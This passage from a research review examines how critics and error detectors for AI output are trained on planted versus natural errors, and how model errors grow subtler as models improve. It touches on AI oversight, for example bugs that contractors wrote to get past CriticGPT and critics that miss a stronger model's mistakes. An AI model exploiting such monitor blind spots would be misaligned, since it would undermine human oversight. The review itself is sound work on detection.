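| Training data | Website: spellchecker | Website: learner patterns | Exams: spellchecker | Exams: learner patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors only | 22.3 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 22.4 |
| Real errors added | 40.5 | 42.2 | 44.9 | 44.4 |

On the exam scripts, the gap fell from more than six points to less than one. With planted errors alone, each corrector had learned to fix the types of error its method planted. On the website texts, the spellchecker method scored 63 on spelling errors and the learner patterns scored 7, but on verb tense the learner patterns scored 20 and the spellchecker method 7. The learner patterns did worse on the exam scripts, probably because they included few misspellings, which were about twice as common there as on the website. When White and Rozovskaya used ten times as much planted text and ran an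 ordinary spellchecker before the corrector, the learner patterns led on the exam scripts too, by 34 to 30.

With language models, the gap between correctors trained on different planted errors also narrows once they train on real errors. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 2, now an old model, to plant errors in Estonian, Ukrainian and German, using only 9,000 to 31,000 real pairs of erroneous and corrected text per language. In German, a corrector trained on Llama's errors scored 71.3, while one trained on errors from the smaller model mT5 scored 55.0. After both had also trained on real errors, they scored 76.8 and 74.8.

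The remaining differences still matter. Training on Llama's errors before real ones gained 2.0 to 2.4 points over training on real errors alone, while starting with random noise gained 0.6 to 1.5. In German, mT5's errors did slightly worse than noise.

A corrector also learns from real pairs what the annotators count as an error, so the narrowing isn't only due to the errors themselves. In Ukrainian, a corrector trained on Llama's errors alone scored 28.4, and real pairs raised its score to 74.1. GPT-4 Turbo, given four examples, scored only 40.1 on the same test, although in Estonian it did about as well as a Llama model trained on real pairs. Luhtaru and colleagues note that 43% of the errors in the Ukrainian data involve punctuation and that GPT models tend to change more than the annotators did.

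Annotators examined 100 Estonian sentences from each generator and judged 25% to 45% of the edits problematic. Many of these replaced a word with a synonym or changed the sentence's meaning. GPT models made fewer such edits than Llama, but Llama's mix of error types was closer to the learners'. The generators planted too few word order and missing punctuation errors, and the correctors trained on their output were weak on those types.

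Newer work often gives a language model a measured error profile to follow. *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection* (2025) describes prompting GPT-4o to plant errors in essays to match each proficiency level's error profile. In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) instead fine-tuned a model on annotated learner texts, and the model's essays contained a broadly realistic mix of errors. With larger amounts of data, automatic graders trained on these essays beat graders trained on ordinary synthetic essays in 11 of 12 comparisons.

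### Planted errors in a phone keyboard

Google has used planted errors to train a corrector for text that people type on their phones, where privacy rules limit access to real examples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, asked the model Gemini Ultra to act as an English teacher and plant errors that students were likely to make. A separate program added typing slips. Gemini also had to correct the grammatical errors it had planted, and the researchers discarded the roughly 40% of examples where its correction didn't restore the original sentence. This filter removes ambiguous errors but favours those that are easy to reverse.

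Scores on an earlier test set, built from web text with simulated typing errors, did not reliably predict how well correctors worked for users. Zhang and colleagues therefore learned a weight for each test sentence from the results of ten correctors that Google had tested with users. The weights improved the predictions for those ten, but the gain on held-out correctors was within the margin of error. Each weight depends only on the correct sentence, so reweighting can make the text more like what people type but can't directly fix an unrealistic mix of errors.

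### From grammar correctors to critics

It is better to compare injectors for a critic after the critic has also trained on natural errors, since a large difference between injectors before that training may nearly disappear. Training on planted errors first and natural errors afterwards also worked for bug detectors. Covering a variety of error types seems safer than aiming for exact proportions, because correctors did poorly on types that their injectors neglected but coped well when the mix was only lopsided. These lessons apply only to training, since almost all the studies here tested their correctors on real errors.

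A critic may also need less precise imitations of natural errors than a corrector. Mita and Yanaka (2021), in *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, trained correctors on one type of error at a time and tested them on words they had not seen corrected. For subject-verb agreement in simple invented sentences, the score fell from 99.6 on familiar corrections to 46.1 on new ones. In real learner sentences, it fell from 87.8 to 6.3. But in the invented sentences, the models usually changed the right word even when they chose the wrong replacement. If critics behave similarly, they could learn to notice a type of error from fairly few variants, though they would still have to explain the error.

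Other advantages of grammar correction are harder to reproduce. Its best error injectors learned from thousands of annotated human errors, and learners' habits change slowly enough for such data to stay useful. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) still takes its error frequencies from collections published between 2011 and 2019. A profile of one model's errors may be out of date when the model's developer releases the next version. Tools like ERRANT also need a correction that is close to the original, which faulty programs don't always have.

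Finally, the errors in these studies came from learners, not from the models that corrected them. A corrector can recognize that "sheeps" is wrong even if many learners don't. A critic closely related to the system it reviews may lack the knowledge to catch that system's errors, much like the models that checked their own multiplications. Work on learners' grammar can't show how to avoid that problem.

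## How natural errors change as models improve

A new model stops making some of its predecessor's errors, so a critic's training data can go out of date even if it once matched natural errors perfectly. Errors may become rarer, which lowers the critic's precision. The mix of error types may also shift, and the remaining errors may be visible only to a reader with more context. Either change can lower recall.

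### Detectors on old and new summaries

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on three generations of summarizer in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. They combined nine collections of human-labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the model that wrote them. The oldest group came from models that predate the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The middle group came from early Transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest came from fine-tuned models such as BART and T5, which are now old too.

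On CNN/Daily Mail, all nine detectors did worse on the newest summaries than on the oldest, with average balanced accuracy falling from 73% to 60%. Tang and colleagues explain that the older models made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves. Each detector had a separate threshold for each group of summaries, so an outdated threshold can't account for much of the drop.

The ranking of the detectors changed too. QAFactEval came first on the oldest summaries, with 80.3% accuracy, but fifth on the newest, with 61.6%. QuestEval moved from last place to third, although its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.7%. About 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries came from the oldest group, so a single overall score would mainly have measured how well detectors caught errors that newer models had stopped making.

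XSum showed no such decline. The eight detectors with results for both groups averaged 58% on the oldest summaries and 60% on the newest. Newer errors are therefore not always harder to detect, at least for detectors that already did poorly on older ones.

The mix of broad error types barely changed. In CNN/Daily Mail summaries, about half of the errors introduced information from outside the article, and this share fell slightly in newer models. In XSum, it stayed at about 70%. Much of the decline in errors on CNN/Daily Mail must therefore have happened within these broad types, where reweighting by type would not have helped. Finer comparisons are risky because two teams that labelled the same XSum summaries reported very different mixes of error. If one team profiles an old model and another profiles a new one, the difference may come from how the teams label errors.

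### Stronger solvers, subtler mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then judge each other's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, which also appeared in knowledge questions and logical reasoning. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors were probably not harder to catch just because they came from harder problems. The study compared models by strength rather than simply by age, but newer models are usually stronger.

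Weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave a judge an easy reason to reject their solutions. Strong models were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface-level errors such as self-contradictions, it found fewer of them in the work of stronger solvers. As models improve, some methods of planting errors will therefore probably become unrealistic sooner than others. An injector that changes one number and leaves the next line unchanged creates a kind of contradiction that strong models make less often. An injector that also recalculates the rest of the solution produces errors closer to those of strong models.

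A critic's precision falls as errors become rarer, and it falls further if recall also drops. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 5% of correct solutions and catches 68% of incorrect ones. If an old model gets 40% of its problems wrong, the critic's precision is about 90%, meaning that about 90% of the solutions it flags are incorrect. If a new model gets only 10% wrong, precision falls to 60% without any change in the critic. If recall also falls from 68% to 17%, precision drops to 27%.

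Frontier models' solutions to olympiad problems are even harder to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and experts labelled all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step checker, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify by the same measure. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it accepted almost every step.

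Newer solvers account for only part of this drop. The problems were also harder, and the experts marked a step as wrong if its justification was inadequate. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, and an open model acting as judge accepted the step. The three solvers all worked from the same set of 80 problems, so comparing them removes much of the difference in problems and grading. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three, and its errors were the easiest to catch for every judge that Pandit and colleagues compared in this way.

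A better base model can make up for some of this. GPT-5, with no training as a critic, scored 69.7 on the test where the step checker scored 37.3. A critic can therefore fall behind because its training data or its base model is old.

### Which errors disappear

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, classified the errors in 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models. GPT-4o described each error, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions into 39 types. Misunderstandings of the problem made up 11.93% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors but 4.83% of the errors of o1-mini, a later model. None of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors were insufficient analysis of boundary conditions, compared with 2.33% of GPT-4o's.

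These are shares of a total that shrank, as the published figures imply about 91,000 errors for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 35,000 for o1-mini. The number of misunderstandings fell by 84%, from 10,907 to 1,699. A type of error can also take up a larger share without becoming more common. This happened with coding agents in *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sorted failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified by the stage at which the agent went wrong. The table gives the number of failures for the weakest and strongest of the paper's seven models, calculated from the published percentages.

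| What went wrong | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open enough of the relevant files | 104 | 11 |
| Opened the files but missed the relevant functions | 28 | 7 |
| Edited the wrong place | 6 | 34 |
| Edited the right place but wrote a faulty repair | 115 | 111 |

The share of failures that were faulty repairs in the right place rose from 45.5% to 68.1%, mostly because failed searches disappeared. The number of these faulty repairs hardly changed. The table leaves out runs that ended too early to analyse. Those runs were more common among the weaker models, so the real drop in early failures was probably larger.

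Crude errors can also hide deeper ones. *Agnostics* (2025) presents a method for training models to program in less common languages, and compares one small model, Qwen3 4B, before and after training. Training reduced the share of its OCaml programs with syntax errors from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions from 60% to 32%, but the share with flawed logic rose from 18% to 25%. The model's logic may not have got worse, because flawed logic is hard to detect in a program full of syntax errors and invented functions.

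Other errors persist because their cause remains. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models use the right functions and parameters for a given version of a software library. Successive GPT models made fewer errors, and invented functions declined the most. But parameters from the wrong version remained a substantial share of the parameter errors across models and libraries. An injector that plants wrong-version parameters should stay useful longer than one that plants invented functions, although its parameter list would need updating as the libraries change. *ProbeLLM* (2026) likewise found that some weaknesses disappeared between versions of OpenAI and Mistral models while others remained.

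Evidence on code from before 2025 is weaker. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that most types of bug were less frequent in GPT-4's code than in code from Codex or GPT-3.5, but that faulty reasoning remained a problem. The survey combines studies that used different tasks and labels, so differences between the studies may explain some of the apparent changes.

The mix also changes when people give models harder tasks, as they tend to do when models improve. In *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a test of matrix calculations, sign errors accounted for 33.0% of failures on 3 × 3 matrices but 17.2% on 5 × 5 ones. Made-up results rose from 17.0% to 47.1%, because models increasingly abandoned the calculation. The weakest group of models made 221 of the 270 sign errors. Gemini 3.0 Pro made none at any matrix size, so a critic trained on planted sign errors would have had none to find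 in its work.

### Errors that need more context

Failed tests are a common way to identify natural errors in code, but they miss more of the problems as models learn to pass tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

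Attempts fell short for different reasons from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't properly fix the problem. They approved few additional changes from Claude Opus 4, though many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now had only poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. These shifts are based on only 30 to 63 passing changes per model, and the maintainers approved just 68% of the human changes, so their judgments varied. Planted bugs often leave out flaws that tests miss, because many injectors keep a bug only if it makes a test fail.

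Some errors can't be detected from the part of a project that a critic sees. For example, a critic that reads one repository (a separately stored body of code) at a time would have little chance of catching inconsistencies between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces. *CrossSWE* (2026) tests agents on features that require matching changes in several repositories. Such inconsistencies caused 44.2% of the GPT model's failures and 41.2% of Claude's. The tasks are designed in a way that makes these errors likely, so the figures don't mean that they are as common in ordinary work.

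An agent's error can also take time to show. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but visible evidence of it typically appeared only around step 16. Some failures were apparent from the agent's behaviour alone, while others could be recognized only by comparing that behaviour with the task's requirements. In *Coherence Collapse*, five agents wrote a repair identical to the reference solution and later destroyed it. A critic that sees only the final code can't detect this.

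Critics therefore do need context, but the evidence that they need more than they used to is less direct. Neither agent study compares successive versions of one model, and agents now get much longer tasks than the short functions in early studies. Longer tasks would require a critic to read more even if the models hadn't changed.

### Does planted data age faster?

Planted data has an advantage as models improve because researchers can rerun the injector on a new model's answers. This keeps the surrounding code or text current, and the injector records each error it plants. Better models also answer harder tasks correctly, so the injector no longer has to work mostly with easy ones. Meanwhile, natural errors become scarcer, and labelling them can be slow. Labelling *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution.

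Rerunning an injector produces the same kinds of errors as before. A rule that swaps operators will still swap operators, and a prompt with a fixed list of error types will still produce those types when a newer model follows it. These planted errors may have been a poor match for natural ones from the start, whereas a collection of natural errors matches one model well at first but becomes less like the errors of later models. After a few generations, either set could be closer to the errors that current models make.

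Planted errors could become more realistic as models improve. The bugs that contractors wrote to get past CriticGPT were harder to find than the natural bugs people had caught at the time. If natural errors become subtler, they may become more similar to those planted bugs in difficulty, though not necessarily in type.

Researchers could measure how quickly errors become outdated as training data by training one critic on planted errors and another on natural errors from the same model, then testing both on errors from each later version. None of these studies did this. Old errors remain somewhat useful because people keep using cheaper, weaker models after better ones appear.

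### Keeping the data current

One remedy is to update the critic that injectors have to fool. McAleese and colleagues did this twice for CriticGPT, but it is unclear how much the updates helped, because they merged the data from all stages into one training set and didn't train a comparison critic on bugs that only had to fool the first version. The study of competing injectors and critics in mathematics suggests a limit, since further training stopped helping when the injector rarely won. Updating the critic also makes the errors harder to catch, but not necessarily more like the current model's.

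Sampling new errors from the current model is a direct way to get natural ones, but Sonwane and colleagues warn that a stronger agent may stop producing accidental bugs. They suggest having the weaker model they are training produce bugs instead, which would suit their purpose of teaching that model to repair code. Those bugs would be less suitable for a critic of the stronger agent, because they would probably include many that the stronger agent no longer makes.

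Fresh samples may not always be worth collecting. Goyal and Durrett's XSum detectors did about as well on a new summarizer when trained only on summaries from several other sources. All the summaries came from the same news collection, and the newest summarizer was a fairly early one, so the result may not hold for a larger jump in ability.

That result also supports mixing errors from several models. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B may make entirely different errors on the same problem. In *CrossSWE*, broken compatibility with existing code and mishandled boundary cases together caused a third of DeepSeek's failures, a relatively high share, while incomplete work was a larger problem for Claude. To keep the list of error types up to date, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) proposes describing each model's failures individually and then building the categories from those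 descriptions. A mix of current models still can't include errors that only the next model will make. Researchers can get some idea of how well a critic will handle such errors by training it without the newest model's errors and then testing it on them.

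## Ways of collecting naturally occurring flaws

Natural errors are unmarked and mixed in with correct work, so researchers need a way to detect them, such as a rater, a test, a known answer, an expert or a user complaint. Each of these methods detects some errors more readily than others, and the collected errors can therefore differ from the errors the model makes overall.

Let $q_k$ again be the share of natural errors that belong to type $k$, and let $d_k$ be the probability that the collection method detects an error of that type. The share of type $k$ in the collection is then

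$$c_k = \frac{q_k d_k}{\sum_j q_j d_j} .$$

In the earlier invented example, wrong operators, missed special cases and misread requirements made up 20%, 30% and 50% of natural errors. Suppose reviewers detect 90%, 60% and 20% of them, respectively. The three types then make up 39%, 39% and 22% of the errors they collect. A critic with the same detection rates would have a recall of 63% on this collection, but only 46% on all natural errors. Dividing each type's count by its detection rate $d_k$ would correct the shares, but researchers rarely know $d_k$, and no correction can restore a type that the method never detects.

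### Answers that raters marked down

A company that trains models on human ratings can collect natural errors by selecting low-rated answers where the rater described a clear problem. OpenAI built CriticGPT's natural test set this way. The search takes almost no extra work because the company already has a large supply of criticized answers, and each error comes with a description.

A low rating without a good description is a much weaker label. McAleese and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about critiques of code labelled this way. The method also misses every error that raters overlook.

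A critic can help find some naturally occurring flaws. When McAleese and colleagues prioritised answers whose critiques their reward model had scored highly, they were more likely to find a real problem and encountered fewer invented ones. However, a collection built this way favours errors that the critic can already find, so it would be a poor test of that critic.

### Failed tests

Researchers can have a model attempt many coding tasks, then test its programs and keep those that fail. The yield depends on the model and the tasks. In Dong's study of automated auditing, about one solution in ten qualified. Researchers can similarly collect bugs that agents accidentally introduce while adding features.

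Tests can label the programs without anyone reading them, and a person has to read them only to identify what is wrong. But the labels depend on the quality of the tests, and earlier sections described "bugs" that came from simulator timing, vague specifications and outdated tests. Tests also don't check for every problem, and they miss many of the flaws that led maintainers to reject working changes in METR's study.

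Tests can expose errors that people miss. McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems and paired solutions that passed the tests with solutions that failed. Contractors saw both solutions with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. The critiques made a small difference that wasn't statistically significant.

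McAleese and colleagues suspect an imbalance of effort, because it took many samples to get a correct solution to such a hard problem, whereas the critic had one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure, and the team didn't study whether more computing power would have helped.

By contrast, CriticGPT did help people on bugs that raters had caught. The critics and tasks also differed, so the way the bugs were collected can't explain the whole difference. But a test set drawn only from raters' complaints would have left out the bugs that raters can't recognize.

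### Known answers and the first wrong step

In mathematics, a known final answer can largely take the place of a test. *ProcessBench* (2024) describes the usual steps. Several models wrote solutions, another model compared their final answers with the reference answers, and the researchers drew a balanced sample of solutions with right and wrong answers. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who had passed a qualifying exam, marked the earliest error in each solution. This produced 3,400 labelled cases, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

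The annotators also read solutions with right answers, so they could find faulty reasoning that still reached the right answer. The researchers discarded any solution with a wrong answer in which the annotators found no error. This is a sensible way to remove bad labels, since a solution with a wrong answer normally contains an error, but it probably also removed the errors that were hardest to see. The number of discarded solutions would be a useful rough measure of how many errors expert annotators miss.

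Marking only the first error leaves later ones unrecorded. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proofs, records the first fatal error, which makes the whole proof invalid, and separately lists local defects that a reader could repair. Complete labels matter when researchers count false alarms. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats any reported error that matches no annotated error as false, so a checker loses precision when it finds an error the annotators missed.

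Automatic labels can be poor. One of the step checkers that Gan and colleagues tested was trained on automatically generated labels, and it scored very low on ProcessBench. They take this as a sign that reliable step labels are difficult to get without people.

### Experts who read every answer

When no test or known answer exists, experts can find errors by reading a model's answers. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) did this for 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. Their collection, ReaLMistake, uses three tasks that they designed to produce many errors people could agree on: writing a mathematics problem that meets several requirements, checking each part of a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. For the third task, they had GPT-4 put factual mistakes into some of the questions, but any errors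 the models made in answering them were natural.

About 62% of GPT-4's answers and 80% of Llama 2's contained errors. Fourteen annotators spent about 90 hours on the work, or six minutes per answer, and a second annotator checked each label. Kamoi and colleagues removed only 3.8% of cases because the verdict was subjective or the error was of another kind.

To check the labels, experts re-judged 35 answers from each model on each task. They found 82% to 95% of GPT-4's errors, depending on the task, and 97% to 100% of Llama 2's. The samples are small, but the results fit the earlier finding that stronger models make subtler mistakes. Expert labels may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

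The good agreement also depends on the choice of tasks. Kamoi and colleagues deliberately avoided subjective tasks, such as judging whether a summary covers the important points, and tasks that require expert knowledge or very long documents. People most need a critic's help with these tasks.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses harder material. Its five datasets contain errors of different origins, and those in the medical set are all natural. That set has 319 exam questions, of which GPT-4 had answered 255 wrongly and 64 correctly. Two clinicians answered each question and evaluated GPT-4's reasoning without seeing the official answer, and they spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked these as unreliable, because an error by the clinicians, an error in the official answer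 or differences between British and American practice could explain the mismatch.

Annotators' expectations can also change the labels. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on this kind of question. The clinician who worked on all the questions then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who shared the second set of reviews, showed no such change. GPT-4's confident wrong answers may have swayed the first clinician until the warning.

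Another of the datasets, CELS, covers law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Models had to argue for both possible answers to each question, so half of the arguments defend a wrong answer on request. Errors in those arguments are closer to planted errors than to natural ones. Reviewers judged the arguments sentence by sentence, and for 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%) only one reviewer objected. Recchia and colleagues left these sentences out of their tests, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but may exclude some of the subtlest errors.

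Experts who agree that an answer is wrong may disagree about why. On the medical set, a clinician who did the same task as the tested models described the same problem as the reference annotation only 34% of the time. For planted errors in two other sets, a model that could compare the correct and flawed solutions named the recorded first error 93% and 74% of the time. These tests aren't equivalent, but they show an advantage of planting errors, which is that a correct version is available for comparison.

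Reading every output in full also turns up errors that checking against an answer key would miss. In a dataset about short programs, GPT-4 explained why each program was right or wrong. Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 explanations that reached the correct verdict. Some of the prompts had revealed the verdict, which made it easier for GPT-4 to give the correct verdict with a flawed explanation.

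### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Software projects keep a history of every change, so researchers can trace a bug fix back to the change that caused the bug. The standard method is called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It looks up which earlier change last modified each line that the fix deleted or rewrote.

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) used this method to build Foresight-SWE, a collection of paired changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a defect and the second repaired it. They found some candidates through maintainers' remarks, such as "broken by" followed by the number of an earlier change, and others by combining changelogs, bug tickets and security notices with SZZ. Most of the candidates failed the checks.

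| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 11,609 |
| Genuine, foreseeable defect, correctly traced, with tests for both changes | 2,262 |
| Old software rebuilt, with tests failing and passing as expected | 815 |
| Usable description of the original task | 492 |
| Sample drawn for the benchmark | 212 |

Only 4.2% of the candidates became validated pairs. The final drop from 492 to 212 came from choosing a smaller sample. Many of the other rejected pairs may have contained real defects, because the checks also removed cases where the tests were unfair or the old software wouldn't run.

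Tracing goes wrong when the last change to touch a line is not the one that broke it. The last change may only have moved or reformatted code that was already faulty, or the line may have been correct until a later change elsewhere made it wrong. Patel and colleagues had a language model check for both problems in every pair from SZZ.

The surviving defects had got past review. In one case, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed it to recognize a virtual environment, an isolated installation of Python, by looking for a standard marker file. Twenty-three days later, users reported trouble because environments made with the tool conda lack that file. Across the 212 pairs, the median gap between the defect and its repair was 88 days. In 129 of them, the test for the defect failed because the code produced a wrong result without crashing.

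These are mostly human defects, since the changes date from 2021 to 2026 and coding agents became common only late in that period. They can still help researchers collect model errors. Patel and colleagues gave 11 models the original tasks without mentioning the defects found later. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the defect. About 1,070 of the 2,332 attempts (46%) passed the original tests but failed at least one later test. Each of these attempts contains a natural model error and comes with a test that exposes it. However, the method finds only errors similar to those programmers made, and only where maintainers noticed, fixed and could reproduce the original defect.

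### Errors known to come from AI

Collecting AI-written bugs directly from project histories requires knowing which code an AI wrote. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) relies on developers' reports. It searched for descriptions of code changes that combined a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase such as "introduced by" and the name of an AI tool. One match was "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search produced 914 changes to inspect by hand, and the researchers added conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers. A bug enters such a collection only if a programmer notices it, blames the AI and writes that down. Programmers may be more likely to mention embarrassing mistakes than ordinary ones.

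Agents' changes are easier to track when the project's records show which agent made them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that a possible fix followed 22.9% of agents' accepted changes within 30 days, but a verified fix followed only 4.5%. A 30-day limit would miss most defects like those in Foresight-SWE, which typically took about three months to repair.

Different ways of tracing errors can lead to opposite conclusions. In the same study, agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of human changes of needing a verified fix. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at which change came immediately before a human bug fix in the same file. For three agents, the agent's changes came before such fixes only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as its share of all changes would predict. But *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes came from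 the same agent, and a collection based on human fixes would miss those errors. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which identified fixes by searching for words such as "bug" and "crash", also found no sign that agents' changes were riskier.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find flaws before anyone fixes them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes running static analysis tools on the code just before and after each AI-written change in more than 6,000 repositories, so that any new warning can be traced to a particular change. This works on a huge scale, but it finds only problems that match a known pattern, and a program based on a misunderstanding of the task may produce no warnings.

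Users' reports are another source, but many never lead to a fix. Patel and colleagues counted 1,988 tickets classified as bugs over five years in the web framework Django, and 947 of them had been fixed. A collection limited to fixed bugs would leave out more than half of the tickets.

### The same code, different bugs

*PROBE*, the comparison of agents' and maintainers' bugs mentioned earlier, offers the clearest evidence of how much the detector matters, because both sets of bugs come from the same code. It used snapshots of 20 software projects from the start of 2025 and searched 13,254 later changes for bugs that were already in the snapshots and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Language models did most of the sorting, which produced 2,457 bugs.

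Roughly one label in ten may be wrong. A model that reviewed all the bugs rejected 8.5% of them, and a person who checked 100 rejected 12. It is hard to tell which labels are wrong, because the model had rejected 17 of the same 100 bugs, and only six of those were among the person's 12.

Ten models searched the snapshots. None found more than 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs. But a panel of other models judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real bugs. A person who graded some of the findings without knowing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases where both reached a conclusion. The table shows some of the types whose shares differed most.

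| Type of bug | Fixed by maintainers | Found by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled extreme or empty value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No code for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

The maintainers and the agents worked on the same projects, so who wrote the code can't explain these differences. Maintainers learn about bugs by using the software and hearing from users. The bugs they identified more often needed a particular computer setup to appear (10.8% against 4.7% for the agents) or someone to look at the output (3.8% against 0.7%). Maintainers also decide which bugs are worth fixing. The agents mainly read the code, and their findings lean towards wrong comparisons and arithmetic, which mutation rules also plant. A collection of natural bugs found by agents could therefore resemble planted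 bugs more than the full range of natural bugs does.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. Other models found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna had found in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of those it had never found. The same problem made capture-recapture estimates too low.

Nobody knows how many bugs remain. *PROBE* fits three curves to the rate at which maintainers fixed bugs over 18 months. The curves fit that period with fairly similar accuracy, and they predict between about 7,200 and 9,400 fixes over ten years. Extended indefinitely, however, they give totals of about 13,000, 15,000 and 748,000.

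### Cost and bias compared with planting

Harder natural errors take experts longer to label, whereas planting an error by rule takes seconds. An expert label took six minutes in ReaLMistake, 29 minutes per clinician in the medical set, and at least two and a half hours in the olympiad collection by Pandit and colleagues.

The advantage shrinks when the planted errors have to be difficult and believable. For a set of graduate-level science questions, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 198 flawed solutions. Experts, most of whom had doctorates, rewrote or modified 165 of them, mainly to make the errors fool more people. For another set, the researchers started with 187 worked solutions and had 95 usable ones left after checking GPT-4's planted errors by hand. Some of the original solutions had mistakes or lacked detail, and some of the planted errors weren't reasonable.

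The two methods also have different biases. Researchers can see which kinds of errors an injector tends to produce and change its instructions, but they have no record of the natural errors that a detector misses. To estimate $d_k$ in the formula above, they could plant errors of each type in ordinary answers and measure what share of each type the usual raters or tests catch. This estimate would rest on the same assumption as fault seeding, applied to each type.

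### Using both

Many researchers train mostly on planted errors and test on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues did this, as did the studies of peer reviews and formal mathematics described earlier. The two-phase bug detectors were also trained on some natural errors at the end.

A third use of natural errors is choosing between versions of a critic during development. With a small natural set, researchers might have noticed sooner that the basic CriticGPT was leaving out some types of error. Such a set has to be separate from the final test, or researchers will choose the version that happens to suit the test.

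A natural test set is also more informative if its errors were found in several ways, such as by raters, failed tests and later fixes, and the critic is scored separately on each group. A critic that does well on errors raters caught but badly on errors tests caught may miss the same kinds of errors as the raters. The critic being tested, or a closely related model, shouldn't have helped find the errors. OpenAI's later code reviewer had this problem, because an earlier reviewing model had raised the known issues it was tested on.
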